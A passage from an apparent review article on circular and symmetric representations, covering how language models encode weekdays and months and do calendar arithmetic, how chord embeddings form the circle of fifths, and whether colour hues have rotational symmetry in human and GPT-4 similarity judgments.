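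The researchers tested whether the two larger models use the circle by changing it and observing the effect on the answer. They took the activations at the starting day's token (the unit of text that stands for the day), reduced them to their five directions of greatest variation, and fitted a linear map from these to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Then they moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model takes the starting day from the circle, it should answer as if the prompt had named the new day.

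The answers shifted towards the new day. In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt that contained the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, at a hundred angles, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

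These results show that the models read the starting day from the circle. They don't show how the models then add two days to it. To compute with the group, a model would have to turn the circle by 51.4° for each day it adds. Small networks that researchers train only on modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a cycle, like hours on a clock) have learned to do something similar. They represent numbers as angles a and b and combine them with identities such as

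cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

which gives the position of the sum without ever counting past the end of the cycle. Engels and colleagues suggested that language models may do the same in their later layers. Their evidence was that Mistral's answer also lies on a circle there, once one subtracts the parts of the activation that the starting day and the number of days explain. But a circle of answers only shows how the model represents the result, and many methods of calculation could end in one.

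### A ring or seven spokes

The seven weekdays occupy only seven points of a circle, so it is unclear whether the arcs between them represent anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they do. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged its activations at layer 28 of 32 for each answer. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they steered the model along the curve, replacing its activation with one point after another, and recorded the output probabilities.

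As they moved along the curve, the probability passed steadily from each day to the next. When they moved in a straight line between two days, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

This is weak evidence about cyclic symmetry, because the method also worked for concepts that have no cycle. The letters of the alphabet and people's ages lie on open curves in the same model, and the correlation for each was 0.999. Smooth steering seems to need only an ordered set of concepts whose neighbours are similar.

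It also depends on the layer. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted a curve in the same way but steered much earlier, at the weekday's own token in layer 2. They used sentences that involve no arithmetic, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal distances along the curve had very unequal effects, because the output hardly changed near a weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. A full turn therefore produced a staircase with seven steps.

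They also computed how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity has a minimum at each weekday. For changes along the ring, it was 3.7 times as high between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In the Llama model, the regions of low sensitivity extend from each day like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title.

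The two sets of results are compatible. When Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, steering at layer 2 still changed the output in steps, and steering at the answer position in layer 28 still changed it smoothly. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a change there affects the output probabilities almost directly. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can push it towards the nearest day. That would also explain why Engels and colleagues got the name of a day at each of the hundred angles where they put the activation.

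When Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of the days from the model's output, the overall effect shrank but the seven peaks remained. This suggests that the steps don't arise only because the model's vocabulary has seven separate names for the days. Still, low sensitivity is indirect evidence. Earlier work found it around the activations that models normally produce, but nobody has established what causes it or whether it reliably identifies those activations.

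### Looking for something between the days

A more direct approach is to look for inputs that put the activation between two weekdays. Time of day is the obvious candidate, since late Monday is closer to Tuesday than Monday noon is. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "very late on Monday" move Mistral's activation towards the next day, and that "very early" moves it towards the previous day.

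Gupta and colleagues found shifts in the same directions in Llama 3.1 8B when they gave it clock times. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases like "notably dusty" produced similar-sized shifts. Almost all the variation due to the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. They then had the model predict a time, with prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates "late" from "early" changed the prediction by one to two hours.

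The arcs don't seem to represent uncertainty about which day it is. If they did, "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves" should put the activation near Tuesday, but it stayed in line with one of the two named days and moved towards the centre of the ring. When the prompt was split evenly between two days, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it indicated only one. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days, because their spokes are too close together to separate cleanly.

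Finally, the researchers looked at 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in the name of a weekday. The typical scatter around each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days, so the activations seemed to fill the arcs. To find the source of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, which showed that most of it had come from the context moving all seven days together, without turning the ring.

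Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This counts against a symmetry under continuous rotation, which would require every point on the ring to be a possible value. But it's compatible with Z₇, whose seven operations move seven points among themselves. The theorem about word embeddings predicts where those seven points lie and doesn't require any points between them.

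It does require equal spacing, but the days are only roughly equally spaced. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between neighbouring days range from 44.3° to 59.8°. Stretching a regular heptagon until it is about a fifth longer than it is wide would produce nearly the same range. Unequal eigenvalues for the once-a-week pair of waves would cause such a stretch, and the months have a stretch of similar size in text8. The difference between the weekend and the working week might be responsible, but the range of angles alone isn't enough to tell.

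In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found a point for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, so the arc between those days may not be empty. The test on web text couldn't have detected this point, because every excerpt ended in the name of a day. The point's position fits the idea from the months that the circle represents time and words have places on it. But the point could equally be an average of two discrete states, Saturday and Sunday, since the weekend consists of both.

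### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic in base 10. They tested the model on questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared the results with ordinary sums.

The model's errors gave a first hint that it doesn't add by rotating around a circle. If it did, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. Yet the model answered every question about months correctly when the answer fell by December of the same year, and only 55% of them correctly when it fell later. Later answers tend to involve larger offsets, which could explain part of the gap. But even with offsets of at most 12 months, the reported figures imply an accuracy of only about two thirds when the answer falls after December. The gap may also depend on the model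 and the prompt, because Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the 144 questions about months that Engels and colleagues asked.

Stronger evidence comes from patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt into another. The researchers looked for a small set of directions, eight for months and weekdays, that they could copy with a predictable effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

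They located the calculation by testing where each kind of copying worked. At the last token of the prompt, just before the block of neurons in layer 18, copying the starting month had the predicted effect 93% of the time and copying the offset 97.5%. Just after that block, copying the starting month mostly failed, but copying the answer worked 85% of the time. For weekdays, all three figures were above 98%. So this block of neurons combines the starting month or day with the offset.

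The model's calculation produces a number, even when the question is about months. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. At layer 18, these transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. They also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the transfers from months gave the expected number (counting answers exactly 100 too high), and none gave the name of a month.

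In the transfers, the model also output different numbers for sums that are equal in Z₁₂. For example, two months after January and two months after the following January are both March, but the first sum is 3 and the second is 15. The model therefore does the addition outside the group and converts the sum to a month afterwards. Many of its errors seem to arise in the conversion, since patching still revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions it answered wrongly.

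### Circles of ten

The model does use circles to add, but they are based on the decimal number system. Earlier work found that language models represent a number using several waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit, so 4 and 14 are at the same point on its circle. The wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Waves with periods of 20, 50 and 100 help distinguish numbers that end in the same digit.

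Feucht and colleagues located these waves using ordinary sums and then changed them in calendar questions. Setting the waves to their values for 6 tended to make the model answer "June". The researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size to get this effect, and the effect varied from prompt to prompt, so the waves probably aren't the only thing that controls the answer.

Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 are irreps of the group of shifts on a cycle of ten. Of these, a cycle of twelve has only the wave of period 2, and a cycle of seven has none. So irreps appear in the calculation, but the symmetry of the calendar doesn't explain which ones.

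Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. They fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. The researchers switched off these neurons in one test and all the others in the block in another.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | All others in the block off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 days ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
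| Months, 1–12 months ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1–24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The neurons are clearly important for all four tasks. But accuracy without them remains well above chance, so the model must have other ways of getting some of the answers.

Weekdays pose a problem for this method that months don't. To add with ordinary numbers, a model has to number the days, and so has to choose a first day. The months have standard numbers, which people use in dates, but some calendars start the week on Sunday and others on Monday. Mathematically, the weekdays are a torsor, which has no built-in starting point, and people haven't agreed on one either. In the patching experiments, Llama-3.1-8B behaved as if Monday were 5. When Feucht and colleagues steered the waves, they got the most consistent results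 by treating Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for either numbering, though the 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays too.

### How the experiments fit together

In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found the circle throughout the layers at the token that names the starting day or month. At the last token, where the model does the addition in layer 18, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

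This accounts for most of the earlier results. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the starting day's token, before the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt. Changing the day there changes the number that goes into the sum, so their interventions would succeed whether the model then rotated a circle or added in base 10. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the circle had returned, so they were changing an answer the model had already calculated. The late circle that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral could also come from converting a number back into a day.

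The models therefore make limited use of the circle. They identify the starting day from its position on the circle, and its position in late layers affects which day they name. Neither fact requires them to apply a shift by rotation. A look-up table that assigns a number to each of the seven points would work just as well if the points were unevenly spaced or out of order.

This account of the arithmetic rests on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues say they can't assume that the mechanism exists in others. They also tested only questions that count forwards, not ones like "what month is four months before July?". Other language models also represent numbers with waves of period 2, 5 and 10, so they could reuse ordinary addition in the same way. The small networks that do rotate circles had learned only modular arithmetic and had no ordinary addition to reuse. But all the language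 models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026, and a larger one that rarely makes mistakes with the calendar may have learned a different method. A good first test would be to copy the result of "6+8=" into a question about months in Mistral 7B, which would show whether that model's late circle comes from a rotation or a sum.

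## Pitch classes and chords

Two shifts of a month or weekday give the same result in either order, but musical chords have a larger symmetry group in which the order matters. Researchers can also make a collection of music exactly symmetric by adding copies of every piece in other keys, then compare it with the original to see how much symmetry the original lacks. But most of the evidence comes from chord symbols and recordings, and it's unclear how much of it applies to words.

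### Twenty-four chords and twenty-four operations

Two notes an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, sound alike. If we count such notes as the same, standard Western tuning has only twelve notes, which musicians call pitch classes. *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) numbers them from 0 for C to 11 for B and places them on a clock, where each step is a semitone.

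Transposition by n sends the pitch class x to x + n, counting around the clock. Singers transpose a song when they start it on a higher note. Inversion sends x to n − x, which reflects the clock and usually turns rising melodies into falling ones. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the dihedral group of a regular twelve-sided polygon. The order of operations matters in this group. If we raise C by a semitone and then invert with n = 0, we get 11, which is B, but if we invert first and then raise the result, we get 1, which is C sharp.

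A triad is a chord of three notes. A major triad consists of a root and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, and a minor triad consists of a root and the notes 3 and 7 semitones above it. C major is therefore {0, 4, 7}. Raising it by a semitone gives {1, 5, 8}, which is C sharp major, while inverting it with n = 0 gives {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. Any transposition preserves whether a triad is major or minor, and any inversion switches between the two.

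The twelve transpositions take C major to the twelve major triads, and the twelve inversions take it to the twelve minor ones. Each of the 24 operations takes C major to a different triad, so the triads form a torsor. This works because the gaps between the notes of C major around the pitch-class circle are all different (4, 3 and 5 semitones), so only the identity maps the chord to itself. By contrast, the chord {0, 4, 8} has three equal gaps, so transposing it by 4 leaves it unchanged.

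Transposition clearly preserves meaning, because a tune in a new key is still that tune. Inversion preserves less. For example, G major followed by C major is a standard ending for a piece in C, but inversion with n = 0 turns it into B flat minor followed by F minor, which has a different effect. Co-occurrence counts ignore order, however, so statistical invariance requires only that G major and C major be as strongly associated as B flat minor and F minor.

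### What inversion adds in Bach

Storan and colleagues tested this on 371 chorales (hymn settings) by J. S. Bach. They recorded the notes sounding at each beat, which gave 24,374 chords, 78% of them major or minor triads. They built M* for the 24 triads by counting how often each pair occurs within three places of each other.

The table has 300 separate entries. Invariance under transposition reduces them to 26 free values: seven for pairs of major chords (0 to 6 semitones apart), seven for pairs of minor chords, and twelve for pairs with one of each. Inversion adds only the restriction that two minor chords must have the same association as two major chords the same distance apart, which leaves 19 values.

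Transposition alone gives an R² of 0.830, and transposition with inversion gives 0.822. The larger group can't score higher, because it averages over larger classes. If pairs of minor chords behaved very differently from pairs of major chords, merging them would have lowered R² by much more than 0.008. By a rough calculation, about half of that drop would occur even if the differences were pure noise, because transposition alone uses seven more averages, and extra averages always fit some noise. The seven extra averages therefore explain very little, which favours the larger group.

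Storan and colleagues also scored other ways of grouping the entries:

| Assumption about the 24 triads | Free values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One ring of 24, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 |
| One ring of 12, each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| The PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Unconnected rings of major and minor chords | 15 | 0.440 |
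| Transposition and inversion, with conjugate operations merged | 9 | 0.435 |

The PLR group is the most informative rival. It also has 24 operations, with exactly one taking any given triad to any other, and it leaves the same number of free values. Music theorists build it from three moves that each change one note of a triad. Applying two of these moves in order takes C major to F major, but the same two moves take A minor to E minor. Invariance under the PLR group would therefore require the same association between C major and A minor, which share two notes and often appear together, as between F major and E minor, which share no notes. The PLR group has the same abstract structure as the group of transpositions and inversions, so the good fit depends on how the group acts on the chords.

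The last row bears on the sceptic's argument that distance explains the months as well as symmetry does. Storan and colleagues consider a strict notion of distance on a group, which stays the same when an operation multiplies both elements from either the left or the right. For the months, this requirement adds nothing to invariance under shifts. For chords, it would give C major the same association with A minor as with E flat minor, and R² falls to 0.435. A looser notion, such as the number of shared notes, could still explain much of the table. But any rule based only on shared notes is invariant under transposition and inversion, so it isn't an alternative to the symmetry explanation.

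The diagonal alone can't explain the high score, because Storan and colleagues' random relabellings keep each chord's association with itself but score far lower.

As a harder test, the researchers checked whether the symmetry helps predict held-out music. They split the chorales in half ten times and used one half to predict the six leading dimensions of the other half's embeddings. The raw table, with no symmetry imposed, predicted slightly better than any of the groupings. With little data, the larger group did better, reaching an average cosine of 0.892 from 12 chorales, while the raw table needed about 50 to match it.

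Averaging removes noise, which helps most when there is little data, but it also removes real differences between keys. The raw table's small advantage suggests that some of these differences recur in both halves of the chorales, so the departure from symmetry isn't just sampling noise.

Bach's choice of keys may be one cause. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) reports that only 18 of the 24 major and minor keys occur in the chorales it used. M* corrects for how often a chord occurs, but not for its role. If no piece is in a certain key, that key's home chord appears only in supporting roles in other keys, where it has different neighbours.

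### Where the circle of fifths comes from

The dihedral group has five irreps of dimension two. In the one numbered h, raising a chord by a semitone turns it by 30h degrees. The theorem then puts the triads at these angles:

major triad, C major transposed by m: 30°·h·m + φ

minor triad, C major inverted with n: 30°·h·n − φ

The corpus determines the angle φ, which sets the offset between the major and minor chords.

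In Bach, the circle with h = 5 is the largest. Each semitone is a 150° turn around it, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, is a turn of 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the circle, in the order C, G, D, A and so on. This order is the circle of fifths, which musicians use because neighbouring major keys share six of their seven notes.

The average cosine between predicted and actual positions on this circle is 0.98, compared with 0.40 after random relabelling. The average falls to 0.94 and 0.80 for the next two planes (h = 2 and h = 3). As with the months, the embeddings come directly from M*, so these figures mostly reflect how symmetric the table is.

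The group doesn't determine that the circle with h = 5 is the largest. In music where chords a semitone apart tended to occur together, the circle with h = 1 could be the largest, and the chords would lie in chromatic order. Transposition alone would produce the circle, without inversion. Inversion adds the prediction that the major and minor chords lie at the same distance from the centre. The cosine ignores vector length, so even a value of 0.98 is weak evidence for that prediction. The comparison of R² values is better evidence for inversion.

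The circle also appears in separately trained models. *Chord Embeddings* (Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2021) trained word2vec on the chords of 88,874 songs from a guitar website. Chords a fifth apart were close together, and so were major chords and their relative minors, such as C major and A minor. These relations were clearer for common chords than for rare ones. G, C and D were among the most common, and the researchers noticed that easier chords tend to occur more often. This breaks the symmetry for a reason unrelated to harmony, since some keys are easier to play on a guitar than others.

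*Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026) describes ChordBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It was trained to fill in hidden chords, using a collection of 679,807 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. Each chord is a single token, so the input doesn't show which notes the chord contains. The paper doesn't mention transposing the training data.

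Storan and colleagues ran ChordBERT on the chorales and averaged its activations for each triad. The averages formed the circle of fifths, with an average cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for random relabellings. However, they chose the layer partly because its leading dimensions matched the irrep with h = 5, and they estimated the kernel from the activations themselves, as with the star names. The result therefore shows only that one layer has a nearly symmetric arrangement.

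### Copying every piece into all twelve keys

Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, tested transposition more directly. They reduced chords to the 24 triads, then trained word2vec separately on first movements from Beethoven's piano sonatas and on Beatles songs. They trained on each corpus once as written and once with every sequence transposed into all twelve keys.

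If an embedding has the symmetry, replacing every chord with the one a semitone higher should have the same effect as rotating the whole arrangement. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues matched the arrangements before and after each such replacement as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes error, which is 0 for a perfect match. They also checked whether each chord's eight nearest neighbours moved with it.

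| Training music | Procrustes error | Overlap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, as written | 0.464 | 0.609 |
| Beethoven, in twelve keys | 0.074 | 0.875 |
| Beatles, as written | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| Beatles, in twelve keys | 0.180 | 0.792 |

For comparison, shuffling the chords across the whole Beethoven collection gave an error of 0.84. The error for the original Beethoven is about midway between that and the error for the copied version, and the original Beatles songs are further from symmetry.

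Copying makes the co-occurrence counts exactly invariant under transposition, because each pair of chords then occurs equally often in all twelve transpositions. As Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, this partly builds the result into the data. The error still doesn't fall to zero, so training must introduce some mismatch, and asymmetry in the original music doesn't account for all of the error there.

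The circle of fifths can appear in embeddings even when the training data has much less symmetry. In the Beethoven embeddings trained on the original keys, a major chord's two neighbours on the circle were its two nearest major chords 98% of the time. The figure for minor chords was 77%. For the Beatles songs, it was 73% for major chords and 75% for minor chords.

These results are compatible with the good fit in Bach. Storan and colleagues compared positions only in the leading planes, and the match was already weaker in the third plane, whereas the Procrustes error covers the whole 64-dimensional embedding, including its weaker and noisier parts. The Beethoven collection also has about half as many triads as the chorales.

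In another control, shuffling the chords within each sequence kept the circle of fifths in order, though it raised the error for the copied Beethoven from 0.07 to 0.17. This suggests that the circle depends mainly on which chords appear in the same passage, and a passage tends to use chords from one key. Key seems to play the same role for chords as season does for months. The chord statistics would be invariant under transposition if composers used every key equally often and in the same way. Composers favour some keys, so the symmetry is only approximate, and copying the music into all twelve keys evens out the difference.

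### Models of recorded and written music

Models that learn from sound have another possible source of symmetry. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) played single notes over three octaves to two unmodified audio models, Jukebox and MusicGen. In both, the notes formed a helix, which rises with pitch and normally makes one turn per octave. For all 92 instruments, the helix fitted the notes better than it fitted random points, although any smooth curve would probably pass that test.

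The shape depended heavily on the sound. A Hammond organ gave a clear helix in Jukebox, while an electric guitar gave one that turned twice per octave. Artificial tones scored best when they contained frequencies one or more octaves from the main note, and a pure tone scored near the bottom. So the helix may come largely from overlapping frequencies in the sound itself rather than from which notes composers put together, and word co-occurrence has no equivalent of these overlaps.

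Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, found rings of twelve features for major and minor chords in two other audio models, MuQ and MusicFM. They left the models unchanged and found the features with sparse autoencoders trained together on copies of the recordings shifted by a semitone. Each ring links a feature to its counterpart one semitone higher. The rings show that the models have matching features for chords in different keys, but the method supplied the transposition. Lin and Xia note that the rings may have twelve members because they shifted the recordings in twelfths of an octave. Their result doesn't measure how symmetric the models' geometry is.

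The best evidence for the test of use comes from Aria, a transformer trained on written notes. Silberschein and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the key from Aria's activations and used them to find directions that separate the keys. When they pushed the activations of pieces in major keys towards the minor key with the same root, 57% of the continuations resolved to the minor key's home chord. Aria therefore uses information about key, but they didn't test whether one rotation would transpose the music from any key, as a computation based on the group would require.

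### Chord symbols and words

A model can learn from which chords appear together in a sequence, just as it can from which words appear together in text. But unlike words in prose, chord symbols have precise definitions in music theory, and researchers simplify them further. Storan and colleagues treat a chord as the same whichever of its notes is lowest, and Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues reduce chords with extra notes to plain triads.

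Note names in prose are far more ambiguous than "May". "A" is one of the most common words in English, and in lower-case text, "a minor" could refer to a chord or begin "a minor injury". The other note names are also letters of the alphabet, school grades and list labels, so their raw co-occurrence would partly reflect alphabetical order.

Even unambiguous names don't match the pitch classes one to one. C sharp and D flat are the same note on a piano but different words. Lahnala and colleagues found that such pairs were often close together in their embeddings, with the sharps consistently to one side of the flats. Transposition acts on the twelve pitch classes, and it acts on the names only after someone decides which names are equivalent.

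No one seems to have published a test of whether note or chord names form the predicted circles in a model trained on ordinary text. *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music* (2025) addresses a different question by having text-trained models write music files from descriptions of genres and styles. Researchers have asked GPT models to judge how similar pitches are, but the models' answers could draw on explicit descriptions of music theory. Books explain the circle of fifths, for example, so a language model could learn it without any symmetry in how often chord names appear together.

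## Hues

The hues form a circle, since red leads through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Symmetry under a group of rotations also requires the relations between hues to stay the same when we turn every hue by the same angle. Red would have to differ from orange exactly as much as green differs from the hue one step further on. The hues clearly don't meet this second condition, while the months and weekdays roughly meet both.

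### What a rotation would have to preserve

Image software often uses the HSV system, which gives each colour a hue angle, such as 0° for red, 60° for yellow, 120° for green and 240° for blue. Rotating the hues means adding the same number to every angle, which is a group action. Many programs have a slider that does this.

The rotation doesn't preserve similarity, however. CIELAB is a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In CIELAB, the 30° step from red to orange is about 40 units long, while the 30° step from yellow-green to green is about 19.

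Lightness varies around the circle too. On a standard screen, the purest yellow has a CIELAB lightness of 97 out of 100 and the purest blue has 32, so a half turn takes the lightest hue to the darkest. If we kept lightness fixed while rotating, saturation (how vivid a colour is) would change instead, because a yellow as dark as that blue is a dull olive. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes a similar irregularity in the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples that form a lumpy surface when plotted in CIELAB, with bumps at the vivid yellows and reds and dips at the blues and greens.

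*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports a direct test of rotation in colour categories. People learned colour names from one another in chains that began with random groupings of colours. The researchers compared the final groupings with those in the World Color Survey, a study of colour naming in many languages, then rotated the groupings around the hue circle by up to 20 steps and compared them again. The match was significantly worse at the largest rotation than with no rotation, whereas rotation would have made no difference if only the regular shape of the categories mattered.

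### Which operations colour space allows

In the 17th century, John Locke suggested that one person might experience violet where another experiences yellow, and that neither would ever find out. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer treated it as a problem about symmetry. A change in someone's colour experience can go undetected only if it preserves every relation between colours that the person could report, such as which look alike and which are lighter.

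Palmer concluded that if someone experienced the colors of the rainbow in reverse order, other people could tell. The reversal exchanges yellow with green, so that person would say that the green band looks lighter than the yellow one.

He found three other operations that might work. They are based on the three pairs of opposites that vision scientists commonly use to organize colour: red and green, yellow and blue, and white and black.

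| Operation | Effect on the hue circle | Where it takes brown (a dark orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap red with green | Reflection | Dark yellow-green |
| Swap yellow with blue, and light with dark | Reflection | Light violet |
| Make all three swaps | Half turn | Light blue-green |

Swapping light with dark solves the problem of yellow and blue, because it takes light yellow to dark blue. Whether the operations preserve the colour categories depends on which categories count. If only the six colours in the pairs matter, all three operations do. But English also has basic words for brown, orange, pink and purple. Each operation in the table takes brown to a colour with no basic name in English, so a person with swapped experiences would have one of their categories in an odd place.

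Palmer's three operations form a group together with the operation that does nothing. Each undoes itself, and combining any two gives the third. But this group doesn't explain a circle. All its irreps are one-dimensional, because each operation either leaves a coordinate alone or reverses its sign. So, unlike the shifts of the months, the group never forces two components to have the same eigenvalue. The red–green axis could be much longer than the yellow–blue axis without breaking the symmetry. Each operation also reverses both yellow–blue and light–dark or neither, so the group allows a single component that runs from light yellow to dark blue.

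Some philosophers hoped that the asymmetries would save functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role. If every inversion changed how a person behaves, inverted spectra would not be a counterexample. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*, a reply to Palmer, rejects this defence. One reason to reject it is that the asymmetries are contingent. Yellow is lighter than blue for humans, but a creature with a perfectly symmetric colour space seems possible. Another reason is that an asymmetry rules out only the operations it conflicts with, so others may remain.

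The first reason matters little for language models, because they learn from what humans write. If people describe yellow as bright and navy as dark, text will contain that asymmetry, even if it is contingent. The second reason does matter, because colour words could still have a smaller symmetry, such as the exchange of red and green, even though rotations fail.

### Colour judgments from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked whether models trained mainly on text could reproduce human judgments of similarity. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of colours as hex codes, which use six characters to specify amounts of red, green and blue light, and asked for a similarity rating. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. For 14 colours, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89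 with human ratings. Multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together, produced the familiar colour wheel from GPT-4's ratings of 23 colours.

The study is evidence that hues form a loop, but it hardly tests whether rotating the loop is a symmetry. The original 14 colours were single wavelengths between 434 and 674 nanometres. Magenta has no wavelength of its own, so it was not among them. Rotating the colours would therefore take some of them outside the set, which makes rotation at best a partial symmetry.

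GPT-4's ratings of musical pitch had a 0.92 correlation with human ratings. The models' ratings fell as notes got further apart but jumped at twelve semitones, the octave. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings produced a spiral that turned once per octave. Before drawing it, Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings of all pairs that were the same number of semitones apart, which makes the table of ratings exactly symmetric under shifts in pitch, apart from the ends of the range. The averaging partly explains the regularity of the spiral, but not the jump at the octave.

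In a colour-naming test, people and models chose from 15 names for each of 330 Munsell colours, in English and Russian. Russian divides what English calls "blue" into a darker *siniy* and a lighter *goluboy*, and GPT-4 made the same division when prompted in Russian. *Siniy* was its most common answer for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 among Russian speakers. This difference between languages complicates Palmer's test of categories, since an operation could preserve the categories of one language but not those of another.

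### Matching colours by distances alone

A high correlation with human ratings can hide differences in detail. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a harder test that also tests for symmetry. They had a table of human ratings of how different the colours in each pair looked, covering every pair of 93 colours and averaged over 426 people with typical colour vision. They made a second table by asking GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from their hex codes. Then they removed the colour names from both tables and tried to match the colours in one to those in the other.

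Only the distances could guide the match. Let D(i, j) be the difference between colours i and j in the first table, and D′(k, l) the difference between colours k and l in the second. The method searches for matching weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ_i,j,k,l [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

Here Γ(i, k) is roughly the probability that colour i in the first table is colour k in the second. The sum is small when Γ matches pairs of colours that are far apart in one table to pairs that are equally far apart in the other.

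| Compared with human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Distances between amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

CIELAB had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but almost completely failed to match. GPT-4 therefore wasn't simply converting the hex codes to one of these two colour spaces and measuring distances. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's activations, though, and its ratings don't show what those activations look like.

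If a rotation preserved all the distances, the method couldn't distinguish the true match from a rotated one. Suppose some operation r leaves the second table unchanged, so that D′(r(k), r(l)) = D′(k, l) for every pair. If we take the true match and apply r to every colour in the second table, every term in the sum keeps its value, so the new match scores as well as the true one. If 24 hues were symmetric under rotations and reflections, 48 matches would tie, and the method would find the true one only by chance.

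The 91.4% success rate is therefore evidence against an exact symmetry that moves many of the colours. This is an inference from the study, whose purpose was to compare models with people. Unrelated asymmetries in the two tables wouldn't favour the true match over a rotated one, so the tables must share asymmetries large enough for the method to find the right match despite the disagreements between GPT-4 and people.

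If exchanging red with green preserved all the distances, two matches would tie, and a single success could still be luck. A study of people makes this less likely. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical colour vision and matched their ratings of the same 93 colours. They did this 20 times. On average, the method's first choice was right for 51% of colours, and the right colour was among its top three for 83%. All 20 attempts did far better than chance. If two matches had tied exactly, about half the attempts should have ended in the swapped match, where only colours that the swap leaves in place could be correct.

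The first-choice rate is lower than for GPT-4, probably because the tables were noisier. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so a group of 128 gave fewer than five ratings per pair on average.

Matching can fail for reasons other than symmetry. When Kawakita and colleagues matched people with typical colour vision to colour-blind people, mostly with red–green deficiencies, the first choice was right only 3.8% of the time. But the lowest sum was also consistently higher than for matches within either group, so no arrangement fitted well. If rotated matches had tied, the sum would have been low even with the wrong colours.

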